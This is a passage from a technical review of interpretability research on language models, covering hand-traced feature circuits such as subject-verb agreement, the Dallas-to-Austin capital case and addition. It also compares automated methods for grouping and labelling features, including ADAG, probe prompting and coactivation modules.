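The other sets of features often damaged the text in different ways, so this failure seems to depend on these three. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the features can substitute for one another and that the model needs at least one of them to write meaningful content. However, they chose features that are more active on introspective questions than on tasks like recipes. If the features were already nearly inactive, suppressing them would have pushed the model in the opposite direction instead of removing anything. Setting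 all three to zero would better test whether the recipe depends on them.

The same uncertainty applies to the "green" pair. Inhibiting the hex-code feature did not change the answer about grass, but it may still have reduced the lead of "Green" over other colours. Inhibiting the colour-naming feature alone did change the answer, so nothing else fully substituted for it. To find out whether the hex-code feature contributed anything, researchers would need to measure how much inhibiting it changes the logit for "Green", both with the colour-naming feature intact and with it partly suppressed.

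## Circuit studies in which researchers assigned roles by hand

Steering or ablating a feature shows that it has an effect, but not what activates it or how the effect reaches the output. To find out, researchers trace a circuit, a small network of features that together produce one behaviour, and assign each feature a role in it. The idea that features have roles comes largely from these case studies. In the best-known ones, researchers assigned the roles by reading about each feature and looking at its connections.

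### Scoring features for one behaviour

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, then looked for the features that mattered most for a chosen behaviour.

One behaviour was making a verb agree with its subject. Take two inputs that differ only in number, "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first input but the feature takes the activation it has on the second:

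$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

A feature for plural nouns should have a large positive effect, because it pushes the model towards "are" even though the text is singular. A feature for schools would be about equally active on both inputs, so its effect would be close to zero. The choice of input pair therefore determines which features count as relevant.

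Running the model again for every feature would be slow, so one can estimate all the effects together from the gradient of $m$:

$$\text{IE} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

This estimate is usually good, but it is too low in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues used a slower version that takes the gradient at ten points between the two activations. They kept the features whose effects exceeded a threshold and scored the connections between them in a similar way. When a behaviour had no natural pair of inputs, they set $a_{\text{patch}}$ to zero, which estimates the effect of an ablation.

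### Jobs in subject-verb agreement

The agreement tests covered four sentence structures. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents…"). In a harder one, a relative clause separates them ("The athlete that the managers like…"), and the model has to ignore the nearer noun. Marks and colleagues found features with three main jobs in the circuit for this harder structure:

- **Number detectors** are active on the subject and register whether it is singular or plural.
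- **Boundary detectors** respond to the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. They help to move the number information to the end of the clause, where the model needs it.
- **Verb-form promoters** make singular or plural verbs more likely.

A second path from the number detectors to the promoters bypasses the boundary detectors. The circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars…", shares over 85% of its features with this one. The model apparently handles the two structures in much the same way, although they are grammatically different.

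To test a circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. With $m(C)$ for the circuit, $m(M)$ for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with everything averaged out, faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. The comparison somewhat favours features, because their circuits also include error nodes, each representing a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream sharply reduced performance.

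To keep labelling by hand manageable, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. This smaller circuit explained much less, with a faithfulness of only 0.21. Because faithfulness measures the circuit as a whole, it can show that a set of features matters without showing that the features labelled boundary detectors really track clauses.

Activation labels can easily miss grammatical roles like these. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe features from activating texts and ablation effects, and the researchers often named a topic, such as politics, but overlooked the grammar, such as plural nouns.

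Features can also do different jobs in producing the same word. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped contexts that the model seemed to process alike, then traced a circuit for each group. In one group, the model predicted "to" before a verb. The circuit had two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly ("They were excited to…") and one for cases with an object in between ("They asked us to…"). The two sets of features have similar effects on the output, so labeling them by output alone would group them together.

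### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could use descriptions of features to correct a model. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies, using Pythia-70M's activity as input. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender instead of profession.

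The researchers found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy, read about each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. For example, they deleted one that is active on words about women in biographies and promotes "husband" and "née", but kept one for nursing terms. They then tested the edited classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| accuracy (%) | profession | gender | worst group |
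|---|---|---|---|
| original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| without the 55 features judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| the same, after retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| without the 55 features with most effect on gender accuracy | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of gender and profession it handled worst. Although retraining used the original biased data, the final result was close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

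Human-readable descriptions clearly worked well here. Deleting the 55 features that people chose gave better results than deleting the 55 with the largest estimated effects on gender accuracy, at least for the worst group. This is possibly because some features help to identify both gender and profession, so deleting those with the largest effects on gender would also remove information about profession.

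However, the experiment did not test activation labels alone, because the people judging the features also saw which tokens each ablation affected most, and the circuit method had already selected features that influenced the classifier. The judgement was also fairly easy, since it only required separating gender from profession. An activation label can be enough for that but still fail to distinguish two features for "green".

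### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The Dallas example in earlier sections is a simplified version of a real case. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it assigned 98% probability to the completion "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model worked out the state first or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

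They built an attribution graph and sorted its important features into supernodes by hand. Four of these show how varied the evidence for a group can be:

- The "capital" group includes four features that are most active on the exact word "capital", as well as features for the same idea in several languages.
- The "Texas" group contains features for various subjects connected with the state, but not specifically with Dallas or Austin.
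- The "say a capital" group includes a feature that promotes the names of US state capitals. It also includes one whose top output tokens look unrelated but which is often active just before the name of a country's capital.
- The "say Austin" group contains features that promote the word "Austin".

One "say Austin" feature is active on landmarks in central Texas. Based on its activating texts, it could easily belong in the "Texas" group, but its main effect on this prompt is to promote "Austin". It therefore helps to produce the answer, whereas "Texas" features represent an intermediate result.

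In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" group with some help from features for "state", while the "capital" features activate "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then promote "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group. "Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

To test this account, the researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by −2. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model answered with other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. Inhibiting "say a capital" led to answers that were not capitals. But when they inhibited the "state" group, "Austin" remained the top answer at 91%, so a group can appear in the diagram without being essential to the answer.

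### Swapping Texas for another state

Lindsey and colleagues also ran the experiment that tests whether the features for two states are analogues. They traced a second graph for the same question about Oakland and took its "California" features. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the "Texas" features by −2 and activated the "California" features. They repeated this with features from other prompts:

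| features put in place of "Texas" | strength | top answer | probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is much stronger evidence for an intermediate step than inhibition alone, because general damage to the model would not produce the correct capital five times. The features for places other than US states needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into this circuit, so groups of features may be analogous to different degrees.

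The experiment does not completely rule out the possibility that "California" features promote "Sacramento" whenever they are strongly active, whatever the question. Making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city would test this. An answer of "Los Angeles" would show that the features represent the state and that other parts of the model select which fact to give.

Changes in the output are also better evidence here than changes in intermediate groups. In these experiments, the researchers fixed attention patterns and held MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. Ameisen and colleagues explain that this nearly guarantees that a direct connection in the graph will also appear in the experiment. If A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will weaken B almost automatically, so changes in C and the final answer are the more informative result.

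Hanna and colleagues reproduced the swap in Gemma-2-2B, with a smaller effect. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and the "California" features by 10. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. Other researchers have since tried to automate the grouping for this kind of prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar pattern with opposites. When they replaced a group of "antonym" features with "synonym" features in the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is", the model answered "little" instead of "large". The same "synonym" features, taken from English prompts, also produced suitable synonyms in French and Chinese. Although the two groups had opposite roles, every "antonym" encoder vector had a positive dot product with every "synonym" encoder vector, and their decoder vectors were at most slightly opposed.

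### Addition

Arithmetic allows a more exact comparison because researchers can test a feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=". For each feature active on the equals sign, they plotted its activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The model works along several paths at once. One finds the last digit, while others estimate the size of the answer with different degrees of precision. Four of the features involved are easy to confuse, because all of them are active just before the model writes 95. If their labels are exact, they should respond as follows:

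| feature | 36+59 = 95 | 37+58 = 95 | 26+19 = 45 | 36+58 = 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numbers ending in 6 and 9 | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| sum ends in 5 | active | active | active | inactive |
| sum ends in 95 | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| sum is near 92 | active | active | inactive | active |

The feature in the first row is one of the "lookup table" features mentioned earlier. It outputs the last digit of the sum for its pair of final digits, such as 5 for 6 + 9. The feature in the second row collects this output from several lookup features that give the same digit, including those for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

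The model needs the lookup step for a mathematical reason. Before the nonlinearity, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If $u(x)$ is the contribution of the first number, $v(y)$ that of the second and $b$ a constant, the input is $h(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + b$. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. This means the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A feature that responds only to sums of 5 therefore can't be computed directly from features for the two numbers. It needs an intermediate step that responds to particular pairs.

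The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of each group's activations. Inhibiting the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. It had apparently added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But inhibiting the features for a final 9 gave 91, when the same explanation would predict 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The interventions are therefore better evidence for the division into paths than for this explanation of the individual answers.

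Before making the plots, Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled some of these features. They labelled a lookup feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next in the ordinary text examples they were using. They also struggled to distinguish features that estimate the sum with different precision.

Information about activation was still useful here. The plots that corrected the labels show only when a feature is active, but they cover every case. The original labels failed because they came from a small, uneven sample of text. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature about refusals or dishonesty, so researchers studying those areas have to rely more on connections and interventions.

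### Features that promote a word

"Say Austin" is a "say X" feature, which researchers define mainly by the output it promotes. The "DAG" acronym example from the first section has groups of these features for "say D_", "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", where the underscore stands for another letter. "Say X" features are most common in late layers and are among the easiest to label.

A feature's name can make it sound more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, only "say 'during'" features that were each active on some. Features tended to be more specific in larger dictionaries. Perhaps each "say 'during'" feature responds to a different reason for using the word. Groups called "say 'during'" on two different prompts may therefore contain different features.

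### How researchers decide what belongs together

Ameisen and colleagues had no fixed rule for grouping features into a supernode. They grouped features by the contexts in which they were active, by their links to tokens or by their connections in the graph, depending on which aspect mattered for the explanation. They occasionally started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

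In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features promote the same later nodes. They are nearly structurally equivalent, so grouping them is easy to justify. Their differences might matter on a prompt about digital cameras.

Other groups are harder to justify by connections alone. The researchers generally wanted members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. Pushing later nodes in the same direction resembles a shared role. Promoting each other is closer to the definition of a community, and structurally equivalent features can't do it in a graph where connections run only forwards. A supernode is thus a practical grouping that mixes several ideas of similarity.

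A supernode can include features that have little in common outside the prompt. In a graph explaining how a model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one feature in the supernode for his name was more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The researchers included it because it contributed to this answer.

Ameisen and colleagues say this work takes "considerable time and effort", because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. They tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by the graph's connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. Hanna and colleagues call the labelling and grouping "highly manual".

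Researchers also make choices when they test the groups. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before seeing the results of their interventions, which is an important safeguard. But Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers for an intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. Intervention strength also varied, and inhibiting "say _A", a group with one feature, had little effect at a strength of −1 but a visible one at −5. These choices of layer and strength make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction.

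The interventions also usually changed a whole group of features at once, so a successful test on a group of six doesn't show that each feature plays the role given in the group's label. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge. They also did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, partly because they deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those indicating that a prompt is a maths problem.

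### What a successful case can establish

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and acknowledge that the sample is biased. They chose the cases from the minority of prompts on which their method worked. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues presented results from Claude 3.5 Haiku rather than their smaller model because the patterns were clearer. The Dallas experiments are good evidence that Haiku can use an intermediate "Texas" representation to find a capital, but they don't measure how often it answers two-step questions this way or how many features in the dictionary have such a clear role.

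Lindsey and colleagues tried to estimate frequency in their study of rhyming poems. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the line ending in that word. Suppressing them there changed the ending from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". These seem to be ordinary features for the word, so an activation label of "rabbit" would be correct but would omit their role in planning the line.

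The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. This may undercount plans, since the model could have a plan that no feature in the dictionary represents. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This measures how often the model follows an inserted plan, which may differ from how often it makes one itself.

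## Automatic grouping of features by role and by label

Sorting the features of one attribution graph into supernodes can take a researcher an hour or two, so doing it by hand for thousands of prompts is impractical. Since 2025, several teams have published methods that automate the sorting. One groups units by what drives them and how they affect the output, while others group features by when they are active or how they are labeled. Comparing these methods could show whether grouping by causal role finds anything that grouping by label would miss.

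### Attribution profiles

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the parts of a circuit by what drives them and what they do, then has language models describe each group. It groups MLP neurons, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rather than learned features, though the method would also work on features. Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than features to explain a behaviour, but earlier work by the ADAG team found that neuron circuits can be about as sparse as SAE circuits.

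Labels normally describe a unit at the token where it is active, using the text around that token and the words the unit promotes there. Arora and colleagues argue that this misses longer-range influence. When they traced neurons' activations back to the input, the eight preceding tokens explained them well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions made at later tokens. For more than half of the predictions they checked, the first-layer neuron that contributed most was at an earlier token.

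They therefore describe each neuron $f$ by two lists, which together form its attribution profile:

$$\text{in}_i(f) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a_f}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{out}_j(f) = a_f \, \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial a_f}$$

Here $a_f$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token of the prompt, and $\ell_j$ is the logit of the $j$-th candidate answer, usually one of the five most likely next tokens. The gradients come from a simplified version of the model in which attention patterns and other nonlinear steps are held fixed, much as in an attribution graph. The input attributions estimate how much of the activation came from each token, and the output contributions estimate how much the neuron raised or lowered each logit.

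Both lists include paths that run through other neurons. Unlike a connection profile, an attribution profile records only the two ends of each path, so two neurons that raise "Austin" through entirely different later neurons can have identical attribution profiles. An attribution profile needs no activation labels, since every entry refers to a token. It omits the marker that opens the text, even though most of the attribution in later layers goes to that marker.

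### The harmonic mean of two similarities

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions, $s_{\text{in}}$, and of their output contributions, $s_{\text{out}}$. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2\, s_{\text{in}}\, s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}$$

Some invented cases show how this differs from a plain average:

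| input similarity | output similarity | plain mean | harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

The harmonic mean of similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. A plain mean would give this pair the same score as a pair that is moderately similar on both sides. The last row could describe two neurons that both respond to "Dallas", one promoting "Austin" and the other suppressing it. The harmonic mean would be zero for "Texas" and "Texas football" in the earlier toy network, whose inputs match but whose outputs don't.

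ADAG averages these scores over the prompts where both neurons are in the circuit. If two neurons never appear in the same circuit, their similarity is zero.

The result is a table $S$ with a similarity for every pair of neurons, which ADAG divides into groups by spectral clustering. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of $S$. The method computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

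and takes the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron $k$ coordinates, chosen so that neurons with strong links to each other lie close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the neurons into $k$ clusters around central points. Spectral clustering is a way of finding communities, but here the links measure similarity of role, so a community is a set of neurons with similar roles. The researcher has to choose $k$.

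### Are ADAG's clusters coherent?

Arora and colleagues tested the clustering on questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. They counted opposing pairs, meaning two neurons in the same cluster whose contributions have opposite signs for every candidate answer. They also measured how uneven the cluster sizes were (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and computed a silhouette score. This runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much more similar to their own cluster than to the next closest. The table gives results for 16 clusters before the slash and 64 after it:

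| method | opposing pairs | unevenness | silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmonic mean | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 |
| plain mean, negative values set to zero | 1.3% / 0.5% | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 |
| plain mean, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.2% / 1.5% | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
| k-means on the joined profiles | 14.4% / 10.3% | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 |

The harmonic mean accounts for little of the large gap between ADAG and k-means, since spectral clustering with a plain mean already reduces opposing pairs to 1.5% or less. K-means also produced very uneven clusters. With 16 clusters, an unevenness of 2.97 corresponds to one cluster holding about three quarters of the neurons and the others sharing the rest equally. In such a clustering, most pairs within a cluster are close to arbitrary pairs, so a high rate of opposition is unsurprising.

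ADAG's design also almost rules out opposing pairs, because their output similarity is negative and so they score zero. The low rate of such pairs confirms that the clustering step followed those scores, but it doesn't show that the features in each remaining pair do the same job. The silhouette score was only 0.19, even though it uses the same profiles as the clustering.

### Descriptions compared with a human's

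After clustering, ADAG averages the profiles in each cluster and has language models describe the inputs and outputs separately. Another model then predicts the profile from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups they had made by hand for the Dallas prompt. For inputs, the language model scored 0.774 on average and the expert 0.779. For outputs, the language model scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648.

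The comparison somewhat favored the language model, because it wrote 20 descriptions of each group and only the best-scoring one counted. For some groups, its description was still clearly worse than the human expert's. Its best input description of the "say Austin" group scored 0.437, while the expert's scored 0.665.

Individual descriptions can be odd even when average scores are good. The input description of one cluster, which ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas", included "hard drinks" and "visited" as examples alongside "Dallas". The short labels can also vary. Cluster 8 appears in one of the paper's lists as a group that suppresses factual city answers and in another as one that suppresses "Phoenix" and "Arizona".

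### Removing clusters on the Dallas prompt

Interventions are stronger evidence that the clusters have the roles their labels suggest. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons from the whole set of capital questions into 64 clusters, then set one cluster at a time to zero while Llama answered the question about Dallas. They report results for 25 clusters:

| cluster removed | probability of "Austin" | main alternatives |
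|---|---|---|
| none | 96.5% | Texas 1.4–1.8% in most runs |
| capital city first token | 0.2% or less | Texas 93.4% |
| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| capital city initiation | 87.9% | Texas 9.3% |
| suppresses southern capitals | 98.4% | Texas 1.2% |
| any one of the other 21 | 94.1–96.9% | |

These results fit the account that Lindsey and colleagues worked out by hand for another model. Without the cluster that promotes capitals, Llama names the state. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, it often names a different state's capital (its answer "Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City").

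Removing the capital cluster had a similar effect on a question about California, changing the answer from "Sacramento" to "California". But removing the "Los Angeles California" cluster on that question left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, so clusters with parallel labels differed in how much they affected the answer. In a larger model, Qwen3 32B, removing a cluster labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%.

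Arora and colleagues report no comparison with random sets of neurons of the same size. Without one, the size of an effect is hard to interpret, although general damage is unlikely to explain the particular answers that replaced "Austin". In another experiment, altering some of the clusters changed how often a model gave harmful medical advice.

### Grouping descriptions with a language model

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a much simpler method that ignores the connections in the graph. They used transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B and had GPT-5 mini do all the labelling and sorting:

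1. Describe each feature from five activating texts and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses.
2. Read the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and the three likeliest answers, and propose groups.
3. Add the remaining features to these groups in batches of 50, or leave them ungrouped.
4. Merge groups that mean the same thing, rename unclear ones and drop irrelevant ones.

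This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

The descriptions also draw on output tokens, so the method does not test activation labels alone. The prompt includes some ideas about causal role, such as instructions to keep features for a concept apart from "say X" features and from features that suppress the concept. It therefore already contains much of what researchers learned from hand-made circuits.

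Patel and colleagues tried the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about other countries. For 97 questions, it produced a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". For two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the method failed to group, and for the third, the graph contained no suitable features. Setting the recovered groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it.

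GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and can infer that Dallas is in Texas, which could bias it toward finding a Texas group. The instructions require it to take group names from the feature descriptions, and the interventions show that the groups it found do affect the answer. However, all 100 questions had an obvious intermediate step, so the test can't measure how often the method would report a plausible step that the model being studied doesn't use.

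### Scores against human groups

Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with human-made groups on 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated. A language model summarised the descriptions of each group's members. A language-model judge then used the summary to identify which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group and which five of ten texts activated its members.

| groups | picked the member | picked the texts | features grouped per graph |
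|---|---|---|---|
| human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| random | 22.1% | 54.7% | |
| guessing | 10% | 50% | |

The automatic groups scored about as well as human ones on the texts and much better on the features. But the task of picking a member rewards groups whose members have similar descriptions, and the method uses that same similarity to form its groups. A researcher who groups two features because they promote the same later node will score lower if the features activate on different texts.

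The task may also have been harder for the human groups because the wrong options came from ungrouped features in the same graph. A human who grouped 34 features out of several hundred probably left out many relevant ones, which would be hard to tell apart from the group's members. When the automatic method had considered every feature, the ones left over were mostly those it had classified as irrelevant. This probably explains part of the increase from 80.8% to 93.4%.

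### Addition as a harder case

The intermediate step in a question about a capital is a familiar thing with a name, so addition is a better test of whether a method can find an unfamiliar mechanism. The method should look for roughly what the case study by Ameisen and colleagues found, which was features for particular pairs of digits and for sums of a certain size.

The description-based method failed this test. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 sums and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. Only 12 names described a possible mechanism for adding. About 65% described tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% described producing a number. One group was for the plus sign in the sense of "at least".

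Yet these groups did well on the usual scores. On 20 of the graphs, the judge picked the right member 87% of the time and the right texts 70% of the time. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works. The same caution applies to their high scores against human groups.

ADAG's clusters look much more like a mechanism. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems, formed 256 clusters and plotted when each one contributed. One cluster mattered mainly when the answer was close to 40 or 140, and another when the answer was even. These resemble rules researchers had already found in the same model, which seems to add by combining many rough heuristics. ADAG could find these patterns partly because it compared neurons across every possible problem, whereas the description-based method worked from ordinary text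 and one graph at a time.

The interventions were less convincing. On 18 + 24, setting any one cluster to zero or doubling it left 42 as the top answer. Removing the cluster labelled "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 93.8%, about the same as after removing most other clusters. As expected, removing a cluster for even sums made odd answers slightly more likely, raising 41 to 2.8% and 43 to 1.5%.

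The labels could still be right if other heuristics make up for the missing one. Researchers could check this by removing several clusters at once.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features by how they respond to a few prompts written for the purpose. For the Dallas question, a language model writes about five "probe" prompts with related content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers record where each feature is most active and apply fixed rules:

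- A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word.
- A feature that peaks on several related content words represents a concept.
- A feature that is active across much of the prompt represents a relationship.
- A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words, such as "is" or "the", is a "say X" feature. Its name comes from a nearby content word, usually the one that follows.

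Features with the same role and name form a group. The probes can correct a misleading first impression. One feature appeared to detect "is" on the original prompt, but on the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules named it "say capital". These roles are still guesses from activation patterns, because the rules don't use a feature's connections or its effect on the output.

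Birardi and Paulo then tested the groups with swaps like the one that replaced "Texas" with "California". They suppressed the groups for one state, amplified those for another, and counted the swap as a success if the new state's capital appeared in the continuation. Across 2,450 pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded. Swaps using random features, matched in number and layer, succeeded in 0.7% of cases. Swaps using the most influential features in the graph, with the same total influence, succeeded in 4.2%.

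The 72.8% success rate is a best case, because the researchers tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups for each pair of states, kept the best one, and searched for a better strength if all seven failed. Always using the state and capital groups at a standard strength succeeded in 43.6% of cases. The random features also had several attempts and a search over strengths, so the extra attempts and searching can't explain the gap between them and the labelled groups.

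The same rules gave uneven results on other subjects:

| question | labelled groups | random features |
|---|---|---|
| author of the book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| first name of a painting's painter | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The comparison with human groups covered only swaps to Austin from the other 49 states. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and a public set of hand-made groups for 38. But the automatic groups amplified 97 features per attempt on average, whereas the human groups amplified four. The human had apparently found a few features that produce most of the effect. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the human's features, none of the 49 swaps succeeded.

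### Modules of features that are active together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped SAE features without using labels. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens of a prompt correlated above 0.9. After removing features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a module.

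This rule is easy to satisfy on a short prompt. If two features are active only on the word "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whatever effects they have. A module may therefore be a chain of features that carry the same information from layer to layer, which is closer to a community or pathway than to a set of features with the same role.

Even so, the modules were effective for steering. When Deng and colleagues suppressed one country's module in Gemma-2-2B and amplified another's, the model answered about the new country in 96% of cases. Changing the fact requested, for example from the capital to the language, worked in 93% of cases, and changing both worked in 90%. Using only the most influential feature from each module gave 83%, 83% and 75%. The method did much worse at changing verbs, for example into the past tense or a synonym, where the three averages for modules were 48%,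 23% and 19%.

The labels of these features often did not indicate their roles. None of the modules found on prompts about Spain had a feature label that mentioned Spain, so searching the labels for "Spain" would have missed them. Some modules for the word "beautiful" included features labelled as being about Scotland. However, the researchers chose the final modules partly by hand, after seeing the effects of ablating them, so the steering results show that useful modules exist but not that the automatic step would select them.

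### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Most of these papers score a grouping by something close to what the method looks for:

| method | what members have in common | main test |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | input attributions and output contributions | similarity and opposition of those profiles |
| Patel and colleagues | descriptions that a language model judges to be related | matching descriptions and texts to the group |
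| Deng and colleagues | activity on the same tokens, then selection by ablation effects | steering |
| Birardi and Paulo | the words on which features peak, across probes | swapping answers |

The swap test is the most convincing of these because it differs most from the rule its method uses to group features. But Birardi and Paulo compared their groups only with random features, influential features and one human annotation, and they acknowledge that they did not test any other grouping method.

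In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) compared several grouping methods on equal terms. They represented each feature by the model's internal states on the tokens where it is most active, and defined the distance between two features as how much one set of states would have to change to become the other. Each method then divided circuits of 50 features into five groups. A language model tested the groups by describing half of a group from its activating text and trying to pick out the other half from a mixture.

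On Gemma-2-2B, the paper's own method scored 0.605, grouping by a language model scored 0.582, and grouping by estimated causal influence scored 0.503. The test measures whether the members of a group have similar activating text. This favours methods that use activating text, so the scores are weak evidence that causal information is less useful than activation patterns. The causal method also grouped features by how much they influence each other, which is different from grouping them by role. For example, a feature for "Dallas" strongly influences one for "Texas", but the two have different roles.

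None of these papers uses interventions to compare a grouping by role with a grouping by label. ADAG's advantage on addition is suggestive, but ADAG used different units, a different model and far more prompts. The choice of unit alone can matter a great deal. When Patel and colleagues applied their method to MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, the share of units it could group fell from 60% to 22%.

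### What ADAG counts as the same role

ADAG can also miss general mechanisms. Neurons for Texas and neurons for California each matter on questions about cities in their own state. If they never appear in the same circuit, ADAG gives them a similarity of zero. Even if a question involved both states, their output similarity would probably be low or negative, because one group would promote "Austin" and the other "Sacramento".

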